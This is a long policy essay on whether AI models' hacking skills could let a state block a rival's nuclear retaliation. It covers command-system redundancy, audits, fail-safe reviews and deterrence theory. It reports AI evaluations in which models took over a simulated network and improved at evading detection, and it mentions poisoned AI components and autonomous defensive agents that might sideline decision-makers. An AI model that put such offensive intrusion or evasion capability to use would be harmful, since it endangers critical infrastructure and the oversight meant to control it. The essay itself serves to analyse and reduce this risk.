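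The missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver the warheads rely much more on software, for example to navigate and receive orders. Schneider is concerned about shared parts, because a flaw in a chip or navigation system used in many weapons could affect all of them, whereas a flaw in one aircraft hardly matters. She thinks a state with lasting access to such parts might be confident enough to risk a first strike, but that this access is extraordinarily difficult to achieve because infiltrating the suppliers would take years. Using several different designs helps, since the attacker then needs a separate exploit for each. Britain, which relies on submarines alone, has less of this protection.

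The best-known attack through a supplier reached the NNSA. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had added malicious code to an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and that customers including the NNSA had received it. The customers had done nothing wrong by installing the update. Heeley recounts that the hackers spent months stealing information before anyone noticed. Altering a weapon would be very different from stealing information.

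The hacking skills of today's AI models probably apply most directly to suppliers. A contractor's office is likely to run commercial software on an ordinary network, much like the simulated research company that OpenAI's models took over in the UK AI Security Institute's test. A break-in there could give an attacker designs, or even a copy of military software to practise on. Having either would remove one of the main obstacles to finding flaws in custom-built equipment, though the attacker would still need a way to reach the equipment.

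### Fifty missiles and a series of audits

In 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with about fifty nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. According to Heeley, officials blamed a hardware fault that disrupted communication between the missiles and their control center, and saw no sign of an attack. About 400 other land-based missiles were unaffected. Officials said they could still have launched the fifty through backup systems.

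The episode shows that shared equipment can fail on a large scale without an attack, since one fault affected roughly a ninth of the land-based missile force at once. But by the officials' account, the backups were available, as they should be in a redundant system. Heeley mentions some evidence that the same error had taken missiles offline before. If so, the Air Force had been operating with a known weakness, but the outage is still weak evidence about whether a hacker could cause one deliberately.

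In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned of an "existential cyber attack", according to a press report that Schneider cites. This was long before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves, and before much of the current modernisation.

Public audits provide more detail, mostly about the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes a GAO audit of six basic practices for managing cyber risk. The NNSA had fully adopted four of them in its ordinary computer systems, which include those used to design weapons. Neither the agency nor its contractors had a complete strategy for continuously monitoring their systems, and the agency had no strategy for managing cyber risk in the technology inside nuclear weapons.

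GAO also found that weak oversight of subcontractors left the NNSA with "little assurance" that they were protecting sensitive information effectively. This is the most worrying finding if attackers are likely to start with suppliers. But the NNSA does not run the networks that carry a launch order, so its failings are only indirect evidence about the security of command and control.

There is less public information about the command networks themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Defense Department to assess their resistance to cyberattack every year. Congress has told the department to plan its cyber defences around specific threats. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how well the department was reducing cyber risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The audit would be much better evidence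 of the networks' security than anything about warhead contractors, although its most useful findings may stay secret.

### New equipment, new exposure

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising American NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years. The Pentagon plans to replace its warning satellites, protected communications satellites and airborne command posts, as well as its land-based missiles.

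Digital replacements can be safer because their owners can update the software, monitor the network for intruders and use better encryption. But they also contain far more code than the machines they replace, which usually means more flaws. Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that may be unproven in some kinds of damaged environment. They want designers to build in security from the computer chips upwards.

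Delays complicate the move from the Minuteman III missile to its planned replacement, Sentinel. In February, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reported on GAO's findings about the project, which involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states. In July, *GAO: Nuclear modernization programs show mixed progress* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reported that GAO's latest review of major weapons programs found several nuclear projects advancing through development and testing, but Sentinel still had significant problems.

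If the replacement is late, the older missile stays in service longer, which may limit exposure to hackers but increases the risk of breakdowns like the one in 2010. Delays can also lengthen the time that old and new equipment must work together, when Hays's concern about the connections between them matters most.

The Pentagon wants to supplement its few large satellites with many smaller ones in several orbits, and to make more use of commercial systems. An enemy would then find it harder to shoot down enough satellites to matter. In Schneider's terms, this moves the network towards many small nodes, which should make it more resilient. But if all the new satellites run the same software, one flaw might affect them all.

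Data quality is also a concern, because the older warning satellites have passed strict certification for nuclear use but some newer systems that may contribute data have not. Hays asks how officers should treat reports from the uncertified systems. A warning from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president, but it is unclear how much weight officers should give a weaker signal from a commercial or experimental satellite.

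AI components add another exposure, because an enemy might tamper with their training data or later feed them misleading inputs. As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He considered it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems, such as those for intelligence and conventional operations. An error there could spread through other systems and shape the advice a leader received, and the leader might not know that AI had played any part. He added that no existing simulation captures how the whole nuclear enterprise would behave in a real crisis, so testing each component separately may miss these effects.

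### Finding flaws before an attacker does

A government can search its own code for flaws with the same models that help attackers. It has the source code, design documents and test equipment, so it could apply the trial-and-error method that Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic to the software in a processing centre or radio terminal. It could look especially for flaws that several backups share, which outsiders would struggle to find without copies of every system involved.

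Secret code cannot be sent to a company's public AI service, so the military would need to run a strong model on its own isolated computers to search the code for flaws. The resulting list of flaws would itself be worth stealing. Some suppliers may refuse to share their code, and a model trained mostly on modern software may do less well with rare programming languages from the 1970s.

AI could also help defend a network while it is running. Hays describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software agents that protect important networks without waiting for human instructions. Such tools could detect an attack and reroute messages faster than people could. One risk he lists is that automatic rerouting might accidentally leave important decision-makers out of the conversation. In a nuclear crisis that could do as much harm as the original attack, so human operators would probably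 need the power to override the software.

Certified nuclear systems are hard to patch, even once a flaw has been found. Certification is meant to establish that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, even in an extreme crisis, and that it works properly with the rest of the command system. A patch changes the system that testers approved, so engineers have to check that the patch works and that it has not slowed a message or disrupted an older machine at the other end of a link. The detailed rules are classified, so outsiders cannot say how long this takes, but it is very unlikely to be as fast as Linux developers' recent patching.

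Some of this caution is good security. Software updates are one of the few ways into an air-gapped system, and the SolarWinds attackers spread their code through an update. A military that rushed out hundreds of AI-written patches could fix many minor flaws but let in one serious intruder. Finding flaws faster is therefore of limited value unless the people who test and approve repairs can also work faster. Until a repair is approved, owners can disconnect a vulnerable machine, watch it more closely or move its work to a different system.

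For the longer term, Schneider offers governments two main choices. They can build several overlapping processing centres and command posts, which is safer but costs more and reduces efficiency. Or they can keep a few well-defended hubs, which is cheaper but relies on defenders keeping every attacker out, an ability she says is hard to prove. Rapid progress in AI hacking strengthens the case for the first choice, provided that the additional centres do not all run the same software. Schneider also recommends keeping manual procedures so that a damaged system loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once.

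### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent and comprehensive check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Congress ordered one in a defense law for fiscal year 2022. The review covered the weapons, NC3 and the warning system, with cyber risks among its main concerns. The Pentagon endorsed the fail-safe review in the same year's review of nuclear policy.

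The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The organisation, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, argues that AI has weakened three assumptions behind earlier safety checks: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that testing can show whether a technology is reliable. A review that took AI into account would examine where governments already use it, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to leaders, and what new weaknesses this creates.

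Reviewers with the right knowledge may be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that most frontier-model developers know little about how nuclear forces operate, and that many of the officers and officials responsible for those forces have a poor grasp of advanced AI. A useful review would need both groups, and the AI experts would need access to some of a government's most secret systems.

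The definition of a fail-safe review concentrates on preventing a launch that should not happen, the "never" half of the always/never requirement. It leaves out the "always" half, which an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would target. A system could pass every test against unauthorized use and still have a flaw that blocks a genuine order. The American law covered reliability as well as safety and security, so its mandate was broad enough to include both halves. Other countries would need to include reliability explicitly in their reviews and look for flaws that their backup systems share.

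## What an attacker would need to block retaliation

A flaw that can block a genuine launch order is useful only to an attacker who can reach the flawed equipment, predict what will happen when it fails, stay hidden until the attack begins, and block the same order on every other route. AI models have made flaws much easier to find, but they help less with these other tasks, and hardly at all with some.

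Governments wanted to attack command systems long before AI could write exploits. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes Canopy Wing, a secret American Cold War program that combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control over nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies and found it chilling. Lindsay, a political scientist, also cites press reports that the United States may have interfered remotely with data in North Korea's missile systems. Even so, he writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to a nuclear command network and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". He wrote before language models could do much useful hacking, so some of the obstacles he lists may have shrunk since.

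### Getting in and understanding the target

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer study behind Pimpale's 2026 article, says that much of the software in nuclear command systems is old and almost certainly has vulnerabilities. Many of the systems are air-gapped, which makes the flaws harder to reach, but attackers can still reach them. Stuxnet, the standard example, was malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and spread to machines with no internet connection. Lindsay, who attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, points out that it took years of preparation and extensive intelligence work to attack a fuel plant, and he expects an operational nuclear force to be a harder target.

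Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a thorough air gap could stop even an early superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. This is most convincing for a computer in a bunker that receives only hand-carried updates, and less so for radios and satellite terminals, which have to accept outside signals to work. Schneider mentions work on delivering malicious code by radio in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* and expects it to make access easier over time, especially for states that already intercept a lot of wireless traffic.

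Better models help with the computer work on either side of the air gap, such as breaking into a supplier's office network or preparing an exploit for a stolen copy of the software. They help much less with getting a person or a device into a guarded site, and they cannot speed up a compromised part's path to a missile or a command post, which may take years.

An attacker who got into a rival's nuclear command systems would still have to know how to use that access to block retaliation. Lindsay notes that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target. The attacker would need expertise in the rival's particular systems and some understanding of the people who operate them. Operators who lose one channel will try to work around the loss, for example by telephone, so the plan could fail even if it disabled the right machine.

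Even the people in charge may not fully understand these systems. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes General John Hyten's 2019 testimony to Congress, when he led Strategic Command. Hyten said he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, but could not fully explain why the system worked so well, because earlier generations had built it fifty years before from many different pathways and structures. An outsider would find it even harder to predict which failures would matter. This should also worry defenders, who may not know which backups depend on the same part.

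AI models could sort through stolen documents far faster than human analysts and use them to build a better simulation of the target, but they could not fill in facts missing from those documents. An agent inside the real network might discover some of these facts by experimenting on unfamiliar services, as the models did in Zero Energy, but each experiment would give the defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

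### Staying hidden and acting on time

Intruders usually need to communicate with their malware. Lindsay explains that the operators of a sensitive intrusion have to track its progress, send new instructions and use other intelligence sources to check whether the victim has found it. Even after malware has crossed an air gap, the gap makes all of this difficult.

A more independent agent would need less contact with the attacker, so better models could help. But frontier models run in large data centres, and decades-old military equipment could not host one. The attacker would have to use a much smaller program or decide most of the plan in advance. In Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra, skill at evading detection also improved less than skill at breaking in.

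The attacker could lose everything it had prepared if the defender discovered the intrusion, because the defender would repair the flaw and look for others. Routine maintenance might also remove the flaw by accident. The need for secrecy limits how the attacker can use a successful intrusion. A state can display its missiles to frighten a rival, but if it reveals that it has broken into a command network, the rival can patch or reconfigure the network. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem. Such an intrusion is therefore of little use for open threats and is mainly valuable in war.

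The attack would then have to take effect before the order to retaliate went out, but not so early that the defender might notice, switch to backups and put its forces on alert. An attacker who chose when to start a war could plan the timing, but most plausible wars would follow a crisis. By then the defender might have launched its airborne command posts and sent submarines and mobile launchers out of their bases, so the attacker would face a different network from the one it had studied in peacetime. Better models could help the attacker adjust its plan quickly, provided it could still reach its malware.

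### Blocking every route at once

Nuclear states send orders over several systems. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that these systems use different frequencies and, if they are digital at all, different software. An attacker who disabled most of them would achieve very little if the order still arrived over a remaining one.

Nobody outside government knows how reliable these routes would be under attack. The 2020 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes obtained through a freedom-of-information request gives a few peacetime standards. For example, it rates the radio connection between airborne launch-control aircraft and missile sites as fully satisfactory at 99% and unacceptable below 96%. Actual performance is classified. Strategic Command also asks the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry it out in time, but leaves this figure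 out of its calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes concludes that the overall chance that a launch order would succeed is unknown, and that the tests may overstate how reliable the system would be in a war.

The following calculation is therefore only an illustration, with invented numbers. If an order can travel by six independent routes and an attacker has the same probability *p* of disabling each one, the chance that all six fail is *p*⁶. If there is also a probability *s* that the attacker has found one shared flaw that disables every route, the chance of total failure becomes *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*⁶. In the last column of the table, *s* is 5%.

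| Chance of disabling each route | All six fail, no shared flaw | All six fail, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 26% | 30% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 99% |

If the routes share no flaw, an attacker with an 80% chance of disabling each one, which would be a remarkable achievement, would still fail to stop the order about three times in four. A 99% chance against each route would give only a 94% chance of stopping the order. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance against each route.

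The shared flaw matters most when the individual routes are hard to attack. If each route has a 50% chance of failing, the flaw raises the chance of total failure from 1.6% to 6.5%, so it accounts for more than three quarters of the risk. It also limits what the defender gains by adding routes. A seventh independent route would halve the 1.6% risk without the flaw, but reduce the 6.5% risk with the flaw only to 5.7%. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. In this calculation, 400 satellites that all ran the same software might count as a single route.

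The need to stay hidden makes the odds worse for the attacker. If the defender had only a 2% chance each month of finding any given intrusion, the attacker would have a 62% chance of staying undetected for two years on one route, but about a 5% chance of doing so on all six.

In real networks, routes differ in difficulty, and few reach every weapon. Buried cables can connect a command post to missile silos but not to a submarine at sea. The attacker would have to cut the last route to each surviving weapon, and some weapons may have only two or three. The reassuring arithmetic applies best to the largest nuclear powers, because poorer nuclear states may have few routes of any kind. With two routes and an 80% chance of cutting each, the attacker would succeed 64% of the time. Lindsay considers the most dangerous pairing to be a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a stronger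 nuclear power that is good at hacking, and his main example is North Korea against the United States.

### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe several obstacles to hacking besides redundancy. They expect command networks to be among the best-protected systems a nuclear state owns, and expect states to use AI to defend them. An attacker that maintains long-term access to such a network also risks discovery, and a rival that found the intruder might retaliate or escalate. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real target.

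An attacker also could not test the whole operation, because nobody can rehearse a simultaneous attack on a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command posts. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, or might believe it and still not be confident enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not accept a pre-emptive strike.

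How certain of success an attacker must be depends on how much retaliation it would accept. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly pointless, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", a view that has long influenced American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. For them, an unreliable cyberattack might still be worth including in a war plan, provided the plan did not depend on it.

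The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) came out in March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The jump in hacking ability since then weakens some of its arguments more than others. Redundancy protects a state less if models are good at finding flaws that its backups share. The limited evidence on evasion suggests that detection is still a serious risk for the attacker. The difficulty of testing an attack has changed least, because even if a better model can build a better simulation, a leader would still have to risk the country on an attack that nobody had tried.

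A leader might make that bet by mistake. Schneider cites war-game research suggesting that having a cyber exploit can make players overconfident, which she considers especially dangerous when the exploit threatens a rival's second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore give good reasons to expect an attack to fail, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody would try one.

### Retaliation without a live order

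Some states have arranged to retaliate even if no order arrives. British missile submarines, for example, each carry a letter of last resort from the prime minister. If a submarine loses contact with home, its commander follows set procedures to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If the commander concludes that it has, they open the letter, which may contain an instruction to fire.

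The prime minister's letter of last resort is on paper in a safe aboard the submarine, so it cannot be hacked. At most, an attacker could interfere with the evidence the commander uses to decide whether Britain still exists. Pimpale guesses that this decision takes some time, but a hidden submarine can wait. The letter might instruct the commander not to retaliate, but an attacker cannot know its contents and could hardly rely on that.

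Accounts of Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, differ. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the Soviet military would switch it on during a nuclear crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would take atmospheric readings. Pimpale disputes the popular image of a doomsday machine and says the system passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, who decide whether to launch. He cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, who said that planners had briefly considered full automation but rejected it because of the risk of accidental war.

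Pimpale's version is probably closer to the truth, since it rests on the recollection of someone from inside the Soviet military. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes something between the two, a semi-automated system, and reports that Russia has kept it. Either way, killing or isolating the leaders in Moscow would not reliably prevent retaliation. But Perimeter has its own sensors and communications, so it may have flaws too, and it gives less protection if it shares equipment with the rest of the Russian system.

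North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. It is unclear whether it has the technology to do this, but the announcement suggests that a weaker state may see automation as a way to make up for having few backups. Past American presidents gave some military officers pre-delegated authority, meaning advance permission to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. Pimpale notes that the current arrangements are secret.

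These fallbacks could make a successful cyberattack backfire. An attacker who cut a government off from its forces might leave a submarine commander or a bunker crew to decide whether to retaliate. They would know less than the government and might have no way to negotiate. The government's leaders might instead have chosen to surrender or to respond with a limited strike. Pimpale similarly argues that killing a country's leaders would leave nobody able to surrender in an orderly way.

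### Delay while other weapons strike

As Press pointed out, an attacker may not need to silence a rival permanently. In his June 2026 article, Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he thinks AI models could find flaws that would help to "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence". Winter-Levy also accepts that a cyberattack might give an attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers, and Lindsay calls cyber operations a force multiplier, useful mainly in combination with other weapons.

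Delaying a launch order is easier than blocking it permanently, which requires defeating every route the order could take. Launching on warning is a chain of steps, from the first sensor reading until the missiles are clear of their bases, and disrupting just one step may be enough to slow it down.

Israel's 2007 air raid on a Syrian nuclear facility is a possible precedent from outside nuclear command. According to press reports that Lindsay cites, Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during the raid. The defences only had to be disabled briefly because the aircraft were already on their way. But Israel risked losing some aircraft if the operation failed, whereas an attacker that failed to block a nuclear power's retaliation could lose its cities.

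Whether a delay of a few minutes would matter depends on which missiles the attacker fires. If they are land-based missiles with a thirty-minute flight, a ten-minute delay could determine whether the defender launches its silo-based missiles before they are hit. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. Pimpale expects leaders to need at least fifteen minutes to assess an attack and order a response, so these missiles might arrive first even without a cyberattack. In that case, a cyberattack would mostly be insurance against a faster response than expected.

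Delay would also matter less against a state that did not plan to launch on warning. A White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to retaliate only after detonations had confirmed an attack, and Pimpale thinks this is probably still true for land-based missiles. If so, the United States already expects to lose many of its silos in a first strike and relies on its submarines to retaliate. Russia and China have both moved towards launching on warning, so slowing their response could disrupt their plans more.

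Even then, the weapons whose orders are easiest to delay are often those for which delay matters least. Pimpale finds that every means of communicating with submarines is vulnerable to disruption, but a submarine that receives its order hours late can still fire unless the attacker has found and sunk it. Missiles in silos have much less time to launch, but their buried cables are the hardest links to cut. Mobile launchers fall in between, because they depend heavily on satellites and the attacker may be hunting them. To delay a launch from silos, an attacker would do better to interfere earlier, with the warning data or the leaders' decision.

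Pimpale's argument about confusion is strongest here. If leaders suspected that hackers had tampered with their warning computers, they might wait for more evidence. He estimates that such doubts could gain the attacker a few minutes and that killing the leadership might gain about ten, though he calls the second figure a rough guess. He gives no separate estimate for hacking the communications themselves.

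Pimpale is probably right that confusion and delay are more achievable than a complete block. Causing them would still require access, knowledge and good timing, and the attacker could not predict how long the confusion would last or how a frightened government would respond. He describes cyberattack as the part of the problem where AI helps most directly, but also the hardest to guarantee. He treats defeating launch on warning as necessary for a disarming strike but far from sufficient, because the attacker would still have to find the surviving weapons and intercept any missiles that were launched.

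### Shared flaws and sudden jumps

AI could improve an attacker's odds most by finding flaws that several backups share. In the calculation above, raising the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of total failure from 6.5% to 21%, even if each individual route were no easier to attack. Mythos Preview found decades-old flaws in widely used code, and code of that kind could appear in more than one military system. The defender already has the software and could find a shared flaw first, but slow approval of fixes might leave it unrepaired for some time.

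Very fast AI progress could make that delay more dangerous. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, the threatened state is vulnerable to the leading state until it adapts. It might not know this, because a better model isn't visible in the way a new fleet or missile-defence system is.

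*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only buy time for a state that lags in AI, because without a comparable AI industry it will be unable to strengthen its second strike quickly enough and will eventually lose its power to resist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. That is true of some improvements to command systems, such as burying more cables or practising manual procedures, but less true of finding and repairing flaws in millions of lines of old code.

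The Modern War Institute essay allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a society. Armed forces would have to test a new capability, change their plans and persuade their leaders to trust it. Delaney thinks a jump in capability would be surprising, given how steadily AI has improved.

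AI models can improve suddenly on particular tasks even when overall progress is steady. Within months, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to succeeding in every completed run. Engineers could hardly certify repairs to a nuclear command system that quickly. Considering only software flaws, the kind of window Winter-Levy describes is already plausible.

Better hacking might delay a response, but an attacker would need other weapons to exploit that window, and these take much longer to build than a new AI model. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need another two to five years to be ready for a disarming strike, mainly because it would have to deploy satellites, interceptors and other hardware. During those years the rival could repair its software and replace suspect equipment, if it realised it was in danger.

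## Why a rival's civilian models can make a deterrent look vulnerable

A state loses little by showing its nuclear missiles to an enemy. They are so hard to defend against that an enemy who knows their number and rough location must still expect some to get through. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph their bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this openness helped keep the peace because each superpower could see roughly how much it would lose in a war.

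A state that reveals an exploit to threaten a rival gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw, a difficulty known as the cyber commitment problem. After Stuxnet was discovered, engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks. A vague threat does not reveal the flaw, but the rival cannot tell it from a bluff. States therefore hide their best exploits, and two nuclear rivals can disagree widely about which of them is stronger.

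### How a hidden exploit distorts a crisis

A state that has secretly broken into a rival's nuclear command system knows it has an advantage but cannot say so, while the victim keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the intruder to see no need to back down in a confrontation. They expect the victim to stand firm too, taking risks it would never accept if it knew its true position.

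A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart their expectations could be. Let *V* be what a state gains if its rival backs down and *C* what it loses in a nuclear war, and count the state's own backing down as zero. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1,000, the state should back down once the chance of war passes about 1%. If it believes that hacking would reduce its losses to 50, it can tolerate a chance of about 17%. The rival, unaware of the hack, still expects it to back down at about 1%.

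Allies could make this worse. A country that relies on the victim's nuclear protection might provoke the intruder, unaware that the protection has failed.

Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether there has been a real break-in and on what the victim believes:

| What the victim believes | No real break-in | Real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | Highest risk of war |
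| A rival is inside and the damage is beyond quick repair | The rival can bluff, or the victim may strike while it still can | The rival can coerce the victim, or the victim may strike while it still can |
| A rival got in, but the repair worked | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

These outcomes are deductions from bargaining theory, and no nuclear crisis has tested them. Gartzke and Lindsay think that hacking adds only slightly to an already tiny risk of nuclear war, but that the increase is worth worrying about because the consequences would be so large.

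### Canopy Wing

Their historical example is Canopy Wing, the secret American program against Soviet command systems. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. According to these documents, the United States planned to make a counterattack impossible by blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack. The plan was also to replace genuine orders to aircraft and submarines with false ones in computer-simulated voices, and to cause interference using the transmitters of the broadcasters Radio Free Europe and Voice of America.

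*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that Washington never hinted at Canopy Wing to Moscow because Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. They may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, after the leak. The public account depends heavily on East German intelligence, so it is uncertain how much of the program the United States built or whether it would have worked. But the program shows that a nuclear state had an interest in attacking its rival's command system in secret, even though the rival's misplaced confidence could have made a crisis more dangerous.

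The leaked documents described particular methods, so Soviet engineers had some idea of what to look for. A government that reads about a rival's AI models today learns much less about what to look for.

### What a published evaluation reveals

The published results on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models are evidence of general hacking skill but include few details of particular flaws. An officer responsible for Chinese or Russian nuclear communications learns from them that American companies have software that is very good at breaking into computers, but not whether anyone has used it against the launch network or what it found there. The officer therefore has a new reason to worry but no specific flaw to repair.

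Stealth aircraft are a closer historical parallel than Canopy Wing. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter it. Published AI evaluations have a similar effect, although they weren't designed to, because they demonstrate a capability but withhold the details a rival would need to defend against it.

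Independent tests of civilian models ease the dilemma that Gartzke and Lindsay described. A claim to be able to hack a rival's command system used to be hard to believe without evidence, and revealing that evidence would ruin the attack. The tests now make the general skill believable without revealing any specific flaw. They cannot show that the skill would work against a nuclear command system, so a sensible rival would have more doubt about its system's security but could not be certain that the system was vulnerable.

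Gartzke and Lindsay wrote that nuclear states would have to imagine that a rival might be inside their systems, whether or not one was, because hacking nuclear command is technically possible and attackers have strong reasons to hide it. Capable AI models make such an intrusion easier to imagine. In terms of Gartzke and Lindsay's table, a state could move from believing that nothing is wrong to believing that a rival is inside, even if the rival has only released a better programming assistant.

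AI may also increase the number of rivals a government has to worry about, from one or two to several. In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay thought that only a few states with mature signals intelligence agencies could attempt such an operation. The need for intelligence, access and secrecy still limits who could carry one out, but technical skill is now much easier to obtain.

### Why an owner cannot prove restraint

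A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The same weights can help a hospital repair its booking system or help an intelligence service search a rival's radio software for flaws. An inspector could not tell from the weights which use the owner intended, whereas a missile silo has only one purpose and can be counted by satellite. Removing the hacking ability would also be difficult, because it comes with the coding skill that customers pay for.

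The developer could open its records to show how customers had used the model. But those records would cover only the copies that the company runs, and its government might hold another copy on a classified network with the safeguards removed. Any flaw the model has already found also remains useful after the company withdraws the model. To reassure a rival, the model's owner would have to prove that nobody had ever used any copy to look for flaws in the rival's nuclear command systems.

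A purely defensive program has the same problem. The United States might search an operating system for flaws to protect its own networks, and China's armed forces might run the same system. If Washington found a flaw, it would have to choose between telling the developer, which helps everyone, and keeping it secret for later use. Beijing cannot observe that choice until a patch appears.

These doubts come as nuclear rivals have fewer ways to reassure each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). The treaty had also provided for inspections and data exchanges. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) sees the nuclear relationship between China and the United States as increasingly shaped by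 widening gaps in perception, more than by any deliberate strategy. AI models are likely to widen those gaps, since each country knows how it uses its own models but can only guess how the other uses its models.

### What makes a civilian model look military

The United States has given its rivals good reason for suspicion. By late April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing institute also had access, but CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure such as power stations, did not. The NSA also has defensive duties, and the pattern may have owed more to bureaucratic confusion than to strategy, because the White House was still negotiating access. Even so, a foreign government could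 reasonably notice that the NSA had the model before CISA did.

US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, intends to use the strongest models it can get, whoever made them. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, whose job covers both attack and defence, told Axios that the command was building systems that could switch between models, including open-source Chinese ones. He said that the command would never release a tool without human control, and that existing rules on hospitals and schools would apply if it trained a model "to go hack an entire country". He meant this as reassurance, but a planner in Beijing might pay more attention to the example of hacking a whole country than to the rules.

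Budget plans and official statements also suggest that the US military intends to use frontier AI in cyber operations. *Massive AI budget hike signals Pentagon shift to more offensive cyber missions* describes a plan to raise Cyber Command's AI budget from $5 million in 2026 to $138 million in 2027. This is a very small sum for the Pentagon, and some of it would pay for cloud systems and intrusion detection, so it is better evidence of intentions than of present strength. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that it was imperative to adopt frontier AI "at speed" and give it to the country's "cyber warriors". A Cyber Command task force is working on bringing AI to top-secret networks, where outsiders could not observe its use. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, General Charles Moore, the command's former deputy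 commander, considers such tools essential for offensive and defensive operations.

A rival cannot rely on an AI company's resistance to military demands. Anthropic resisted some of the Pentagon's demands, which might have reassured rivals, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Yet the department was still using Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Official Declares AI Models as Revolutionary Warfare Tools*. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* relays a Politico story, based on a leaked email and two anonymous sources, that the Pentagon wanted to turn such models into weapons. A rival could rely on a company's resistance even less in a war, when the government could put far more pressure on the company.

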